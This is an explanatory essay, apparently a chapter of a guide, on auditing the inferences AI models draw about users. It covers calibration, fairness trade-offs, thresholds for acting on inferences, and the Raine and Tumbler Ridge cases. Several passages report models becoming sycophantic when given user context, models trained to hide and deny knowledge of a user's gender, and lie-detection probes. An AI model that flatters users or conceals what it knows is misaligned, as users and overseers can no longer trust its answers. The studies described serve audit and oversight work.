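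A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and this assistant is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because a calibrated model would have been right about 180 times, give or take 4. If the auditor had checked only 10 inferences and found 7 true, they couldn't conclude much, because a calibrated model would get 7 or fewer right about 7% of the time. Both calculations assume that the inferences are independent. Twenty inferences about each of 10 users would be much weaker evidence than one inference about each of 200 users.

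When a model states many different confidence levels, auditors often use the expected calibration error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) computes it by sorting inferences into ten bands of confidence, measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of inferences in each band. A model can get a perfect score of zero without distinguishing one user from another. For example, if 140 of 200 users are parents, a model that assigns every user a 70% chance of being a parent has zero calibration error. A better model might assign 95% to 100 users, of whom 95 are parents, and 45% to the rest, of whom 45 are. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is better (0.15 instead of 0.21), so auditors should report both measures.

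### What models can infer from ordinary text and images

Much of this research goes back to *Beyond Memorization* (2023), in which Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, matched the labels for attributes such as location, income and sex about 85% of the time with its first guess. But the labels came from people who had read the same comments, so the figure measures agreement with a careful human investigator. The dating-site study took its labels from what the writers had said about themselves.

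In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran the Staab method with GPT-4o on the histories of 208 real Reddit users. After they filtered out direct self-disclosures, the model's accuracy was 92.1% for age and sex combined. They counted an age estimate as correct if the model's range contained the user's age, which is generous because a wide enough range would contain almost anyone's age.

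Chat histories are closer than public Reddit comments to what an assistant sees. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, first removed every message it recognized as an explicit statement about the user's demographics, then guessed those attributes from the remaining messages. The scores below are weighted F1, which counts larger groups more heavily than macro F1 does.

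| Attribute | Always naming the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For age, the language model barely improves on the conventional classifier. The country score is high, but Brazilians are mostly identifiable because they write in Portuguese, and the filter may have missed some disclosures, since it was the same model. In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, the gender score rose to 0.88, but 174 of them were men. Always answering "man" would have scored about 0.74, so Llama's lead over the base-rate guess was smaller than in the full group.

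News reports tend to leave out the base rate. Under the headline *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reported accuracy of up to 61%. The underlying study, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), sorted 668 ChatGPT users into three classes per trait, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and always guessing the largest class could do better. The researchers claim only that their classifiers beat chance "in multiple cases". They trained those classifiers specifically for this task, so the results show what information the chats contain rather than what ChatGPT infers from them.

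Photographs can reveal a lot about where someone is. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, assembled 525 outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out any that showed famous landmarks or anything else that directly gave away the place. Gemini-3-Flash located 58% of them to within 25 kilometers and 26% to within one kilometer, while GPT-5-mini located 48% and 17%. Guessing the same city for every photo would rarely come close. The method took the model through a structured search for clues and cost less than 20 cents a photo.

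A model can also raise its accuracy by answering only the easy cases. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 508 everyday videos and let them answer "unknown". Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the gender of the person behind the camera with 78% accuracy from whole videos and 88% from single frames, but it declined to answer 43% of the time with the videos and 86% with the frames. Human guessers, who always answered, got 67%. An auditor should want a model to decline when the evidence is weak, but should then report the share of cases answered alongside the accuracy. Studies of unmasking anonymous accounts routinely report results this way. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports finding up to 68% of the true matches at a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct.

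For ordered traits such as age, the size of the error matters too. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) had Gemini guess people's traits from the advertisements they had seen. Gemini chose the right age bracket only 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the base-rate guess, but it was off by less than one bracket on average, while the base-rate guess was off by two.

All these experiments measure what a model or classifier could infer when asked, so an auditor still has to score the inferences that the assistant makes in deployment.

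### How far to trust a stated confidence

Current models differ widely in how confident they are when they guess who wrote something. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which was written by a 17-year-old boy, which by a 28-year-old woman and which by a 45-year-old man. Random matching would be right a third of the time on average.

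| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Across the study's matching tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about equal to its accuracy, but its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so its individual ratings didn't help identify its errors. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were on average slightly more confident when they were wrong. Sending only the low-confidence guesses to a human reviewer would therefore have been a poor way to catch these models' errors.

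These numbers don't measure how often models misjudge people's ages in general. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they defy expectations. The teenager wrote formally, and the oldest writer joked about hockey. The signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can recheck the ages. The study does show that accuracy can change a lot with the prompt. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. When asked to estimate the ages without a list of options, Claude came close to the teenager's age in only 26% of trials.

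*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) also found poor calibration in a test of eight models on 14 concepts that social scientists measure in text. Calibration was poor whether the researchers asked the model for its confidence or computed it from the model's output probabilities. Models that measured the concepts well were not reliably better calibrated, so an auditor has to test accuracy and calibration separately.

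### Whom the errors fall on

In the ChatGPT histories, Llama correctly inferred the gender of roughly three in four users. It recognized 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. An auditor who checked only how often each label was correct would have missed this gap, because "man" was right 79% of the time and "woman" 76%. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it treated questions about Linux, software and finance as signs that the user was a man. Such a rule can be accurate overall in a group that is two-thirds male, but most of the people it misclassifies are women with technical interests.

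The same pattern appeared with country and age. Llama correctly identified the country of only 53% of Pakistani users, and often inferred from fluent English or technical skill that someone lived in the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. With so few people, its true success rate could be as high as about 5%, which would still be poor.

It seems natural to ask for a model that is equally well calibrated for every group and also makes equally many mistakes about each. In general that is impossible if the trait is more common in one group than in another. Suppose an assistant estimates whether users are new to programming, and gives everyone a rating of either 80% or 20%. The auditor tests it on 100 users from each of two countries:

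| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 50 | 32 |
| Rated 80% | 50 users, 40 of them beginners | 20 users, 16 of them beginners |
| Rated 20% | 50 users, 10 of them beginners | 80 users, 16 of them beginners |
| Beginners it misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Others it takes for beginners | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The ratings are perfectly calibrated in both countries. But if the assistant simplifies its answers only for users rated 80%, half the beginners in country B get answers they can't follow, compared with a fifth in country A. The company could adjust the ratings until the error rates in country B were also 20%. About 39 users there would then be rated 80%, but only about 26 of them (65%) would be beginners, compared with 80% of the users given that rating in country A.

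This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the program answered that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements could be true, and that year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a general version of the conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

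The auditor therefore has to choose which measure matters more, preferably before seeing the results. The choice depends on how the assistant uses the estimate. If it uses the rating to decide whether to ask a question, calibration probably matters more. If the beginners it overlooks get useless answers, the share of beginners it misses matters more. Better evidence reduces the conflict between the two measures, and a statement like "I've never written code before" nearly removes it.

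### When there is no answer key

A survey can record someone's age, but there is no record of whether a user was stressed or meant harm at a given moment. To check inferences like these, the auditor has to use a substitute for the truth, and every substitute has its own bias.

An auditor can check a model's estimate against what the user says later, for example by recording the estimate at the third message and comparing it with what the user reveals at the tenth. Conversations offer plenty of material for checking estimates of mood. Zaman and Garimella had Llama classify all 1.24 million messages in their collection, and it found personal information in 34.5% of them. Of those, about 12% concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood, while under 2% gave an age. However, people who talk about their feelings may differ from those who don't, and a user who never mentions distress may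 still be distressed. A user might also say she is stressed because the assistant has just asked whether she is. The method is less useful for checking estimates of criminal intent, because people who want help with a crime seldom say so afterwards.

Another substitute is the judgment of outside readers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three annotators judged 1,983 attributes that Llama had extracted from conversations. They found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real rather than synthetic, which is another reason not to rely on invented users. When they were unsure, it was usually because the model had overgeneralized, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. The annotators often disagreed, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance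 and 1 is perfect. They were recruited online, and trained clinicians might agree more about distress. But any outside reader, even a clinician, sees only the text, so their labels are a better test of whether the text supports an inference than of whether the inference is true.

The user's own account is an alternative, and probably the best one available for emotions. Participants in Cögendez and colleagues' study took a standard personality test, so questionnaire scores served as the "truth" in that study. But people misremember how they felt, and some don't recognize their own distress. They may also agree with a plausible description just because they were shown it, so the auditor should ask before revealing what the model inferred. Self-report is nearly worthless for checking intent in the cases that matter most, because people with bad intentions have a strong reason to lie.

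Scoring the model against each substitute separately is more useful than merging them into one answer key. If three out of five readers think a message shows stress, the auditor can put 0.6 into the Brier formula as the outcome, and the model then gets its best score by assigning stress a probability of 0.6. A model whose inferences match the readers' judgments but not the users' own is reproducing how strangers see those users, and may have picked up the strangers' stereotypes.

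### Does accuracy make an inference reasonable?

There is a good case that high accuracy shows a model's inferences are reasonable. Evidence supports a conclusion, at least roughly, when people who draw such conclusions from such evidence are usually right. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, in every group the auditor can think of and well above the base rate, it must be responding to something real, even if nobody can say what. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Justice Kagan's use of hit rates rests on a similar idea, and an auditor can measure a hit rate without relying on the model's explanations.

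Some evidence is off limits however well it predicts. Suppose an assistant infers pregnancies almost perfectly because its operator bought pharmacy records it had no right to see. The accuracy makes the intrusion worse, if anything. The pension fund in *Manhart* had its averages right and still lost. Accuracy also depends on the method and the population, so it can be lost when either changes. An assistant that makes accurate inferences about American office workers might do badly with people in Lagos. Even where its average accuracy is high, its inference about a particular user may be wrong.

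Conversely, a false inference isn't necessarily a fault, as with Alice's long weekend. If a model is calibrated, a quarter of the inferences it makes with 75% confidence will be false. If all of them were true, the model would be underconfident.

Poor accuracy is therefore stronger evidence against a method than good accuracy is for it. If an assistant gives people like Alice a 70% chance of chronic illness, but only 25% of them are chronically ill, the estimate is wrong regardless of any argument about the word "again". Even if 70% of them are, the auditor still has to find out what the assistant relied on.

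## Testing what is done with an inference of age, intent or distress

Suppose an assistant correctly estimates a 25% chance that Alice has a chronic illness. It could ignore the estimate, ask her how long she has been unwell, or write to her manager about long-term arrangements. The assistant's response is proportionate if it fits both the strength of the inference and the harm a mistake would do.

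### When to act on an uncertain inference

Acting on a false inference is a false alarm, and failing to act on a true one is a miss. Let p be the probability that the inference is true, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting then costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not acting costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose an unnecessary question about her health causes Alice 1 unit of harm by annoying her, while not asking causes 9 units if she is chronically ill. The assistant should ask if the chance that she is ill is above 1/(1+9), or 10%, so a 25% chance is enough. Telling her manager about a chronic illness she doesn't have might cause 9 units of harm, and leaving a real one out of the email only 3, since she can add it herself. The assistant should mention the illness only if the chance is above 9/(9+3), or 75%, so at 25% it should leave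 the illness out.

M covers only the harm that the action would have prevented. If showing someone a helpline number averts one death in a hundred, then M is a hundredth of the harm of a death. The rule also needs a calibrated p, because an overconfident assistant crosses every threshold too early. Somebody has to choose M and F, and an operator that fears lawsuits over misses and loses little from false alarms will be tempted to set F too low.

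American negligence law has a closely related rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause.

### One dangerous user in 100,000

The rule gives surprising results when the thing to detect is very rare. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is planning serious violence. A detector flags 99% of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9% of everyone else alone (its specificity). Among 10 million users, it would do this:

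| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1% of the flags are right (99 of 10,099) because so few users are dangerous. The flag is still informative, since a flagged user is almost 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one.

A 1% chance that a user is in trouble can be enough to justify offering a helpline. If an unwanted phone number does the user 1 unit of harm and the offer would spare a user in trouble 1,000 units on average, the threshold for offering it is about 0.1%. A police visit does an innocent person far more harm, because it exposes private writing, may leave a record and occasionally ends in injury. If we put that harm at 1,000 units and the harm the call would prevent at 20,000, the threshold for calling the police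 is 4.8%, so a 1% chance doesn't justify the call.

I made those costs up, someone might object, and a mass shooting is bad enough to justify a hundred frightening visits.

If the preventable harm is 200,000 units instead of 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the operator should apparently call the police about every flag.

Besides ordering a visit or doing nothing, the operator can have a person read the conversation first. Suppose reviewers clear 95% of the harmless users and mistakenly clear 10% of the dangerous ones. About 89 dangerous and 500 harmless users remain, so the probability that a remaining user is dangerous rises to 15%. Skipping the review would lead to visits to 10 more dangerous people and 9,500 more innocent ones. An auditor should therefore compare each action with the next milder one instead of with doing nothing. The 15% is optimistic, though, because reviewers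 read the same text as the detector and will tend to make the same mistakes.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 60% of the flags from a detector for such conversations would be correct. An operator can also measure that detector's accuracy much more easily, because it has many true cases to test on. The operator may know of only a few dozen cases of planned mass violence, so any claim of 99% sensitivity for detecting them would be doubtful.

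### Do inferences change ordinary answers?

Most inferences can at worst distort a piece of advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), the study of everyday conversations that MIT summarized, measured this distortion using conversations from 38 students, who made an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as overly agreeable if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The changes below are in percentage points.

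| Model | Agreeable without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The evidence suggests that the models did not agree more because they had worked out what each person wanted to hear. Participants had rated how well two of the models understood their personality, and higher ratings were not associated with more agreement. Artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three models. The stored profiles also came with an instruction to personalize, which may account for much of their effect. An auditor who repeats the test should also try a stranger's profile with the same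 instruction. If agreement rises just as much, the inference about this user isn't causing the rise.

The inference did seem to affect political explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and participants rated how close the answers came to their own views. Access to the conversation made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe the person's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to those politics on a four-point scale. These inferences were accurate, but someone who asks for an explanation of a tax policy hasn't asked for one that suits their politics. This is a correlation among 38 students, and people whose views are easy to guess may differ in other ways.

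In August 2026, the experimenter behind the emoji pairs tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 for the opposite pattern, in which a model's estimates reflect a stereotype but its advice doesn't. Given only a fictional character's name, the models estimated an income of about $42,000 for José and about $111,000 for Wei. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for everyone. In a second test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 or more and the second's at about $85,000, but its salary advice to them differed by only about 2%.

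Small open models had behaved very differently from the commercial ones. Pushing their internal estimate toward higher socioeconomic status raised their salary recommendations by 141%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenter changed the small models' activations directly but could change only the wording given to the commercial models. Gemini also gave its income estimates when asked, after it had given the salary advice, so it may not have made them before then.

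The stylistic cues did affect recommendations. A cheerful request for a book, with an emoji, brought more romance, and a blunt one brought more science fiction and thrillers. The experimenter guesses that training has led these models to use a user's group when that looks like personalization but not when it looks like discrimination. That would roughly follow the rule for acting on an inference, since a reader can easily ignore a bad book recommendation. But the tests were small, so although none of 40 answers about chest symptoms dismissed the user's worries, the true dismissal rate could be as high as about 7%. The much larger study by Tonneau and colleagues did find shifts in answers about health and salary.

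### ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age

Companies also build some inferences into their products on purpose. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. If the system predicts that the person is under 18, the account stays open, but ChatGPT reduces content such as gore, sexual or violent role-play and extreme dieting.

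An age prediction can override the date of birth the user entered. A stated age is weaker evidence than most of what users say about themselves, because a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to lie.

OpenAI's policy is to apply the protections when it isn't confident about someone's age. This low threshold may well be proportionate because the restrictions are fairly mild. If the company thinks missing a teenager is four times as bad as restricting an adult, it should apply the protections once the probability that a user is a teenager reaches 20%. Four out of five accounts at exactly that level will belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults whom the system had put in teen mode. Even a well-calibrated system would lead to such complaints, so they don't show that the predictions are poor. An auditor would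 need error rates to show that, and neither of OpenAI's pages gives any.

When the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the harm includes having to correct the error. The adult can restore full access by sending a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the picture, and stops predicting the person's age after verification. Some of the users in TechRadar's report saw the check as an invasion of privacy. The restrictions also affect some adults more than others, since a crime novelist loses more than someone who wants recipes.

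In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its help page, the availability of verification now varies by account. Adults who were moved into teen mode by an updated prediction can verify at any time, while others have to check whether their settings offer it. People can also object by email. An auditor should try these routes with real adult accounts and record how often they work and how long they take.

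Australian law requires social media platforms to detect young users. Since December 10, 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts, or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The law presumably doesn't cover an ordinary chat assistant, because it applies to services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with one another, but its standard would be easy to apply to one. Like the American rule on credit reports, the standard concerns the procedure, so one 15-year-old getting an account doesn't by itself prove a violation.

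The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, does not prescribe a technology, but it does not accept a self-declared age on its own. Platforms also may not make government ID the only way to prove age. In January 2026 the regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. To judge whether the platforms' steps were reasonable, an auditor would also need to know how many of those accounts belonged to people over 16 and how many younger children still had accounts.

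### Self-harm flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The central allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI* is that the company's software detected a user's distress and the company did too little about it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. The complaint alleges that the moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, describes a tenfold increase in flags over time.

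Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would suggest that OpenAI had the technical means to respond more strongly, though ending a conversation with someone in distress carries risks that refusing to print song lyrics doesn't.

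OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its court answer that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both sides' numbers could be right, because a system can flag hundreds of messages, mention help a hundred times and carry on the conversation in between.

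An auditor would have to find out what the flags meant and which parts of the system received them. A score of 90% for self-harm content means that a message very probably discusses self-harm, not that the writer has a 90% chance of attempting it. The flags also came from separate moderation software, so the chat model may never have received them. But a rising series of flags is stronger evidence about a person than any single flag, and a response that was proportionate to the first may be inadequate for the hundredth. A fair test would check whether the system responded more strongly as the evidence grew.

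The public record is incomplete. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal and wrote in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed (OpenAI, 2025). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 such suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. No trial appears to have tested the Raines' allegations yet.

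### The referral that OpenAI did not make

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, the company discovered that she had opened a second account.

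An OpenAI spokesperson defended the high bar for referrals to police by citing privacy and the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals, according to CGTN (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm that now represents victims, quotes a further concern that officers who turn up unannounced could distress a young person. These are real harms of false alarms, but they would be weak reasons for not referring a particular user if a human review had already found strong evidence against her.

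The families' lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. The newest complaints add that the company's public relations side overruled the investigators, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the executive named in the complaints had any part in the decision, or that public relations played a role. The suits also allege that OpenAI kept quiet "because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Citizen Tribune's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of US lawsuits over Canada mass shooting*.

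That last allegation, if true, is an example of the rare-event problem. If thousands of accounts looked similar and only one belonged to a killer, each referral would be very unlikely to be right. If reviewers had instead narrowed thousands of flags to a few dozen credible threats, the case for calling the police would have been much stronger. An auditor would want the number of accounts at each stage and a sample of the conversations that reviewers cleared.

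OpenAI has since changed its criteria. According to O'Leary's letter, they now allow for users who never mention a target, means or timing, and the company would refer the same account today. This suggests that the old threshold was why the company didn't refer it, since the June conversations are the same. The new criteria don't settle whether the old threshold was unreasonable at the time, because the company revised it with help from outside experts and wrote the letter after the killings. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in April for not alerting the police, but an apology isn't a finding of legal fault.

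Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, and only a limited subset gets a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. People can appeal a ban. Parents of linked teenage accounts may get an alert about acute distress, but not access to the conversations. These graded steps are sensible on paper, but a ban is an odd middle step for someone who may be dangerous, because it removes both her access to the tool and the company's view of what she does next, unless she returns under another account and the company notices.

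The litigation is still at an early stage. Seven families sued in a US federal court in April, and 30 more plaintiffs followed in September, as did the province of British Columbia. No court has tested the province's allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. In November, it argued that conversations with AI have the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

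A judge has since refused to keep the chats entirely sealed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a further motion of December 7. In it, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. The company offers the refusals as evidence of care, but they could also be evidence of how much its systems had detected. However, a refusal usually responds to one request and needn't reflect any inference about the person.

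### What someone should have known

A company that infers nothing about its users can still treat them unreasonably. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which is what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. An earlier claim in British Columbia alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the planning, which would be actual knowledge (Fortune, 2026). In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a court accepted that argument, it would rule out constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge.

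The best-known American case on this is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. Nobody had warned her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must protect the intended victim if he "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine", that the patient is seriously dangerous. The second half of that phrase imposes constructive knowledge, so a therapist can't avoid liability by failing to draw a conclusion that competent colleagues would have drawn. The court accepted that therapists often predict violence wrongly, and said that a mistake apparent only in hindsight isn't negligence. California's legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

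*Tarasoff* probably does not cover chat assistants. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) cites Bryan Choi, a law professor, who points out that a chatbot lacks a therapist's special legal relationship with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor, adds that AI companies lack a therapist's training and professional accountability. No established profession reads chat logs for danger, so it is hard to say what professional standards would require. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the same article that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one, and that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat.

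A rule that counts only actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to look. For example, the main US law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience website only if the operator actually knows that a user is under 13. California's privacy law partly addresses this by treating a business that willfully disregards a consumer's age as if it knew the age. A constructive knowledge standard goes further, because even an honest failure to notice can count as knowledge.

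Requiring companies to notice every danger that a careful reader would means more monitoring. They would have to read or scan everyone's conversations, and people in distress may stop confiding in an assistant for fear that it will report them. Sharma warns that biased tools could flag minority groups more often. These objections are strongest against a duty to infer intent and report it, and much weaker when the model only has to answer well in a conversation it is already processing.

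To test for missed inferences without relying on hindsight, an auditor can mix conversations that ended badly with similar ones that ended harmlessly, remove the endings, and ask qualified readers what they would have concluded and done at each point. The harmless conversations are essential because readers who know that every case ended in tragedy will find warning signs in all of them. If most readers would have recognized a child or a crisis and the assistant didn't, its failure was probably unreasonable. If the readers couldn't tell the two sets apart either, the bad outcome alone is no reason to blame the assistant.

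The rule for acting also applies to these omissions. Suppose Alice mentions, while asking for help with her sick-leave email, that her neck is stiff and the light hurts her eyes. Together with a fever, these can be signs of meningitis. The probability may be low, but advising her to get medical help at once takes only a sentence and might prevent severe harm. An assistant that only polishes the email fails her, even if it makes no false claim about her.

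## Running the audit on a deployed assistant

Which tests an auditor can run depends on what the company gives access to, from a public chat window to the model's activations.

### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information such as probabilities, and white-box access covers everything inside the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system. Logs and saved profiles belong in this last group, so an auditor with only white-box access couldn't see what the product had saved about Alice.

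| Access | What the auditor can do | Audit questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat window | Send minimal pairs and follow-up requests, correct the model and watch its later answers | Relevance, proportionate use and challenge; support only indirectly |
| Interface that returns probabilities | See how likely the model was to choose each word | The same, plus better evidence on support and confidence |
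| Stored memories and logs | See what the system saved, for how long, and what happened to real users | Reliability, proportionate use and challenge |
| Activations | Read an estimate, change it and see whether the answer changes | Support, and whether the estimate caused the treatment |

None of these levels settles reliability by itself, because the auditor also has to know the truth about the users.

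Seeing the model's probabilities mostly saves an auditor from having to collect many answers. Suppose the word "again" in a prompt raises the chance that the model's next word is "condition" from 2% to 6%. An auditor who sees only answers would need about 370 with the word and 370 without it to have a good chance of noticing the change, while one who sees the probabilities can read it off.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, and developers decide whether to grant even that.

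Whether an auditor gains more from extra queries or from more access to the model depends on the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated audits with varying resources in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In one simulation, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, a task similar to testing whether an assistant treats two groups differently. With a reasonably large auditing program, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another simulation, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Full access raised the score by about 0.19 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

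These were small classifiers with five inputs, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a chat assistant, but the pattern makes sense. A difference in treatment shows up in the answers, while a dishonest developer picks a substitute that looks normal. Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors on four large language models. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, so access to activations is of limited use if the auditor's probe was trained on a different kind of lie.

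Outside tests can reveal a lot about what a model knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. With the best outside methods, a smaller model guessed the gender correctly more than 90% of the time, and activation readings helped it less. Those outside methods require more control over the conversation than a public chat window offers. Training had also fixed the gender in advance, so the models never had to infer it from what a user wrote.

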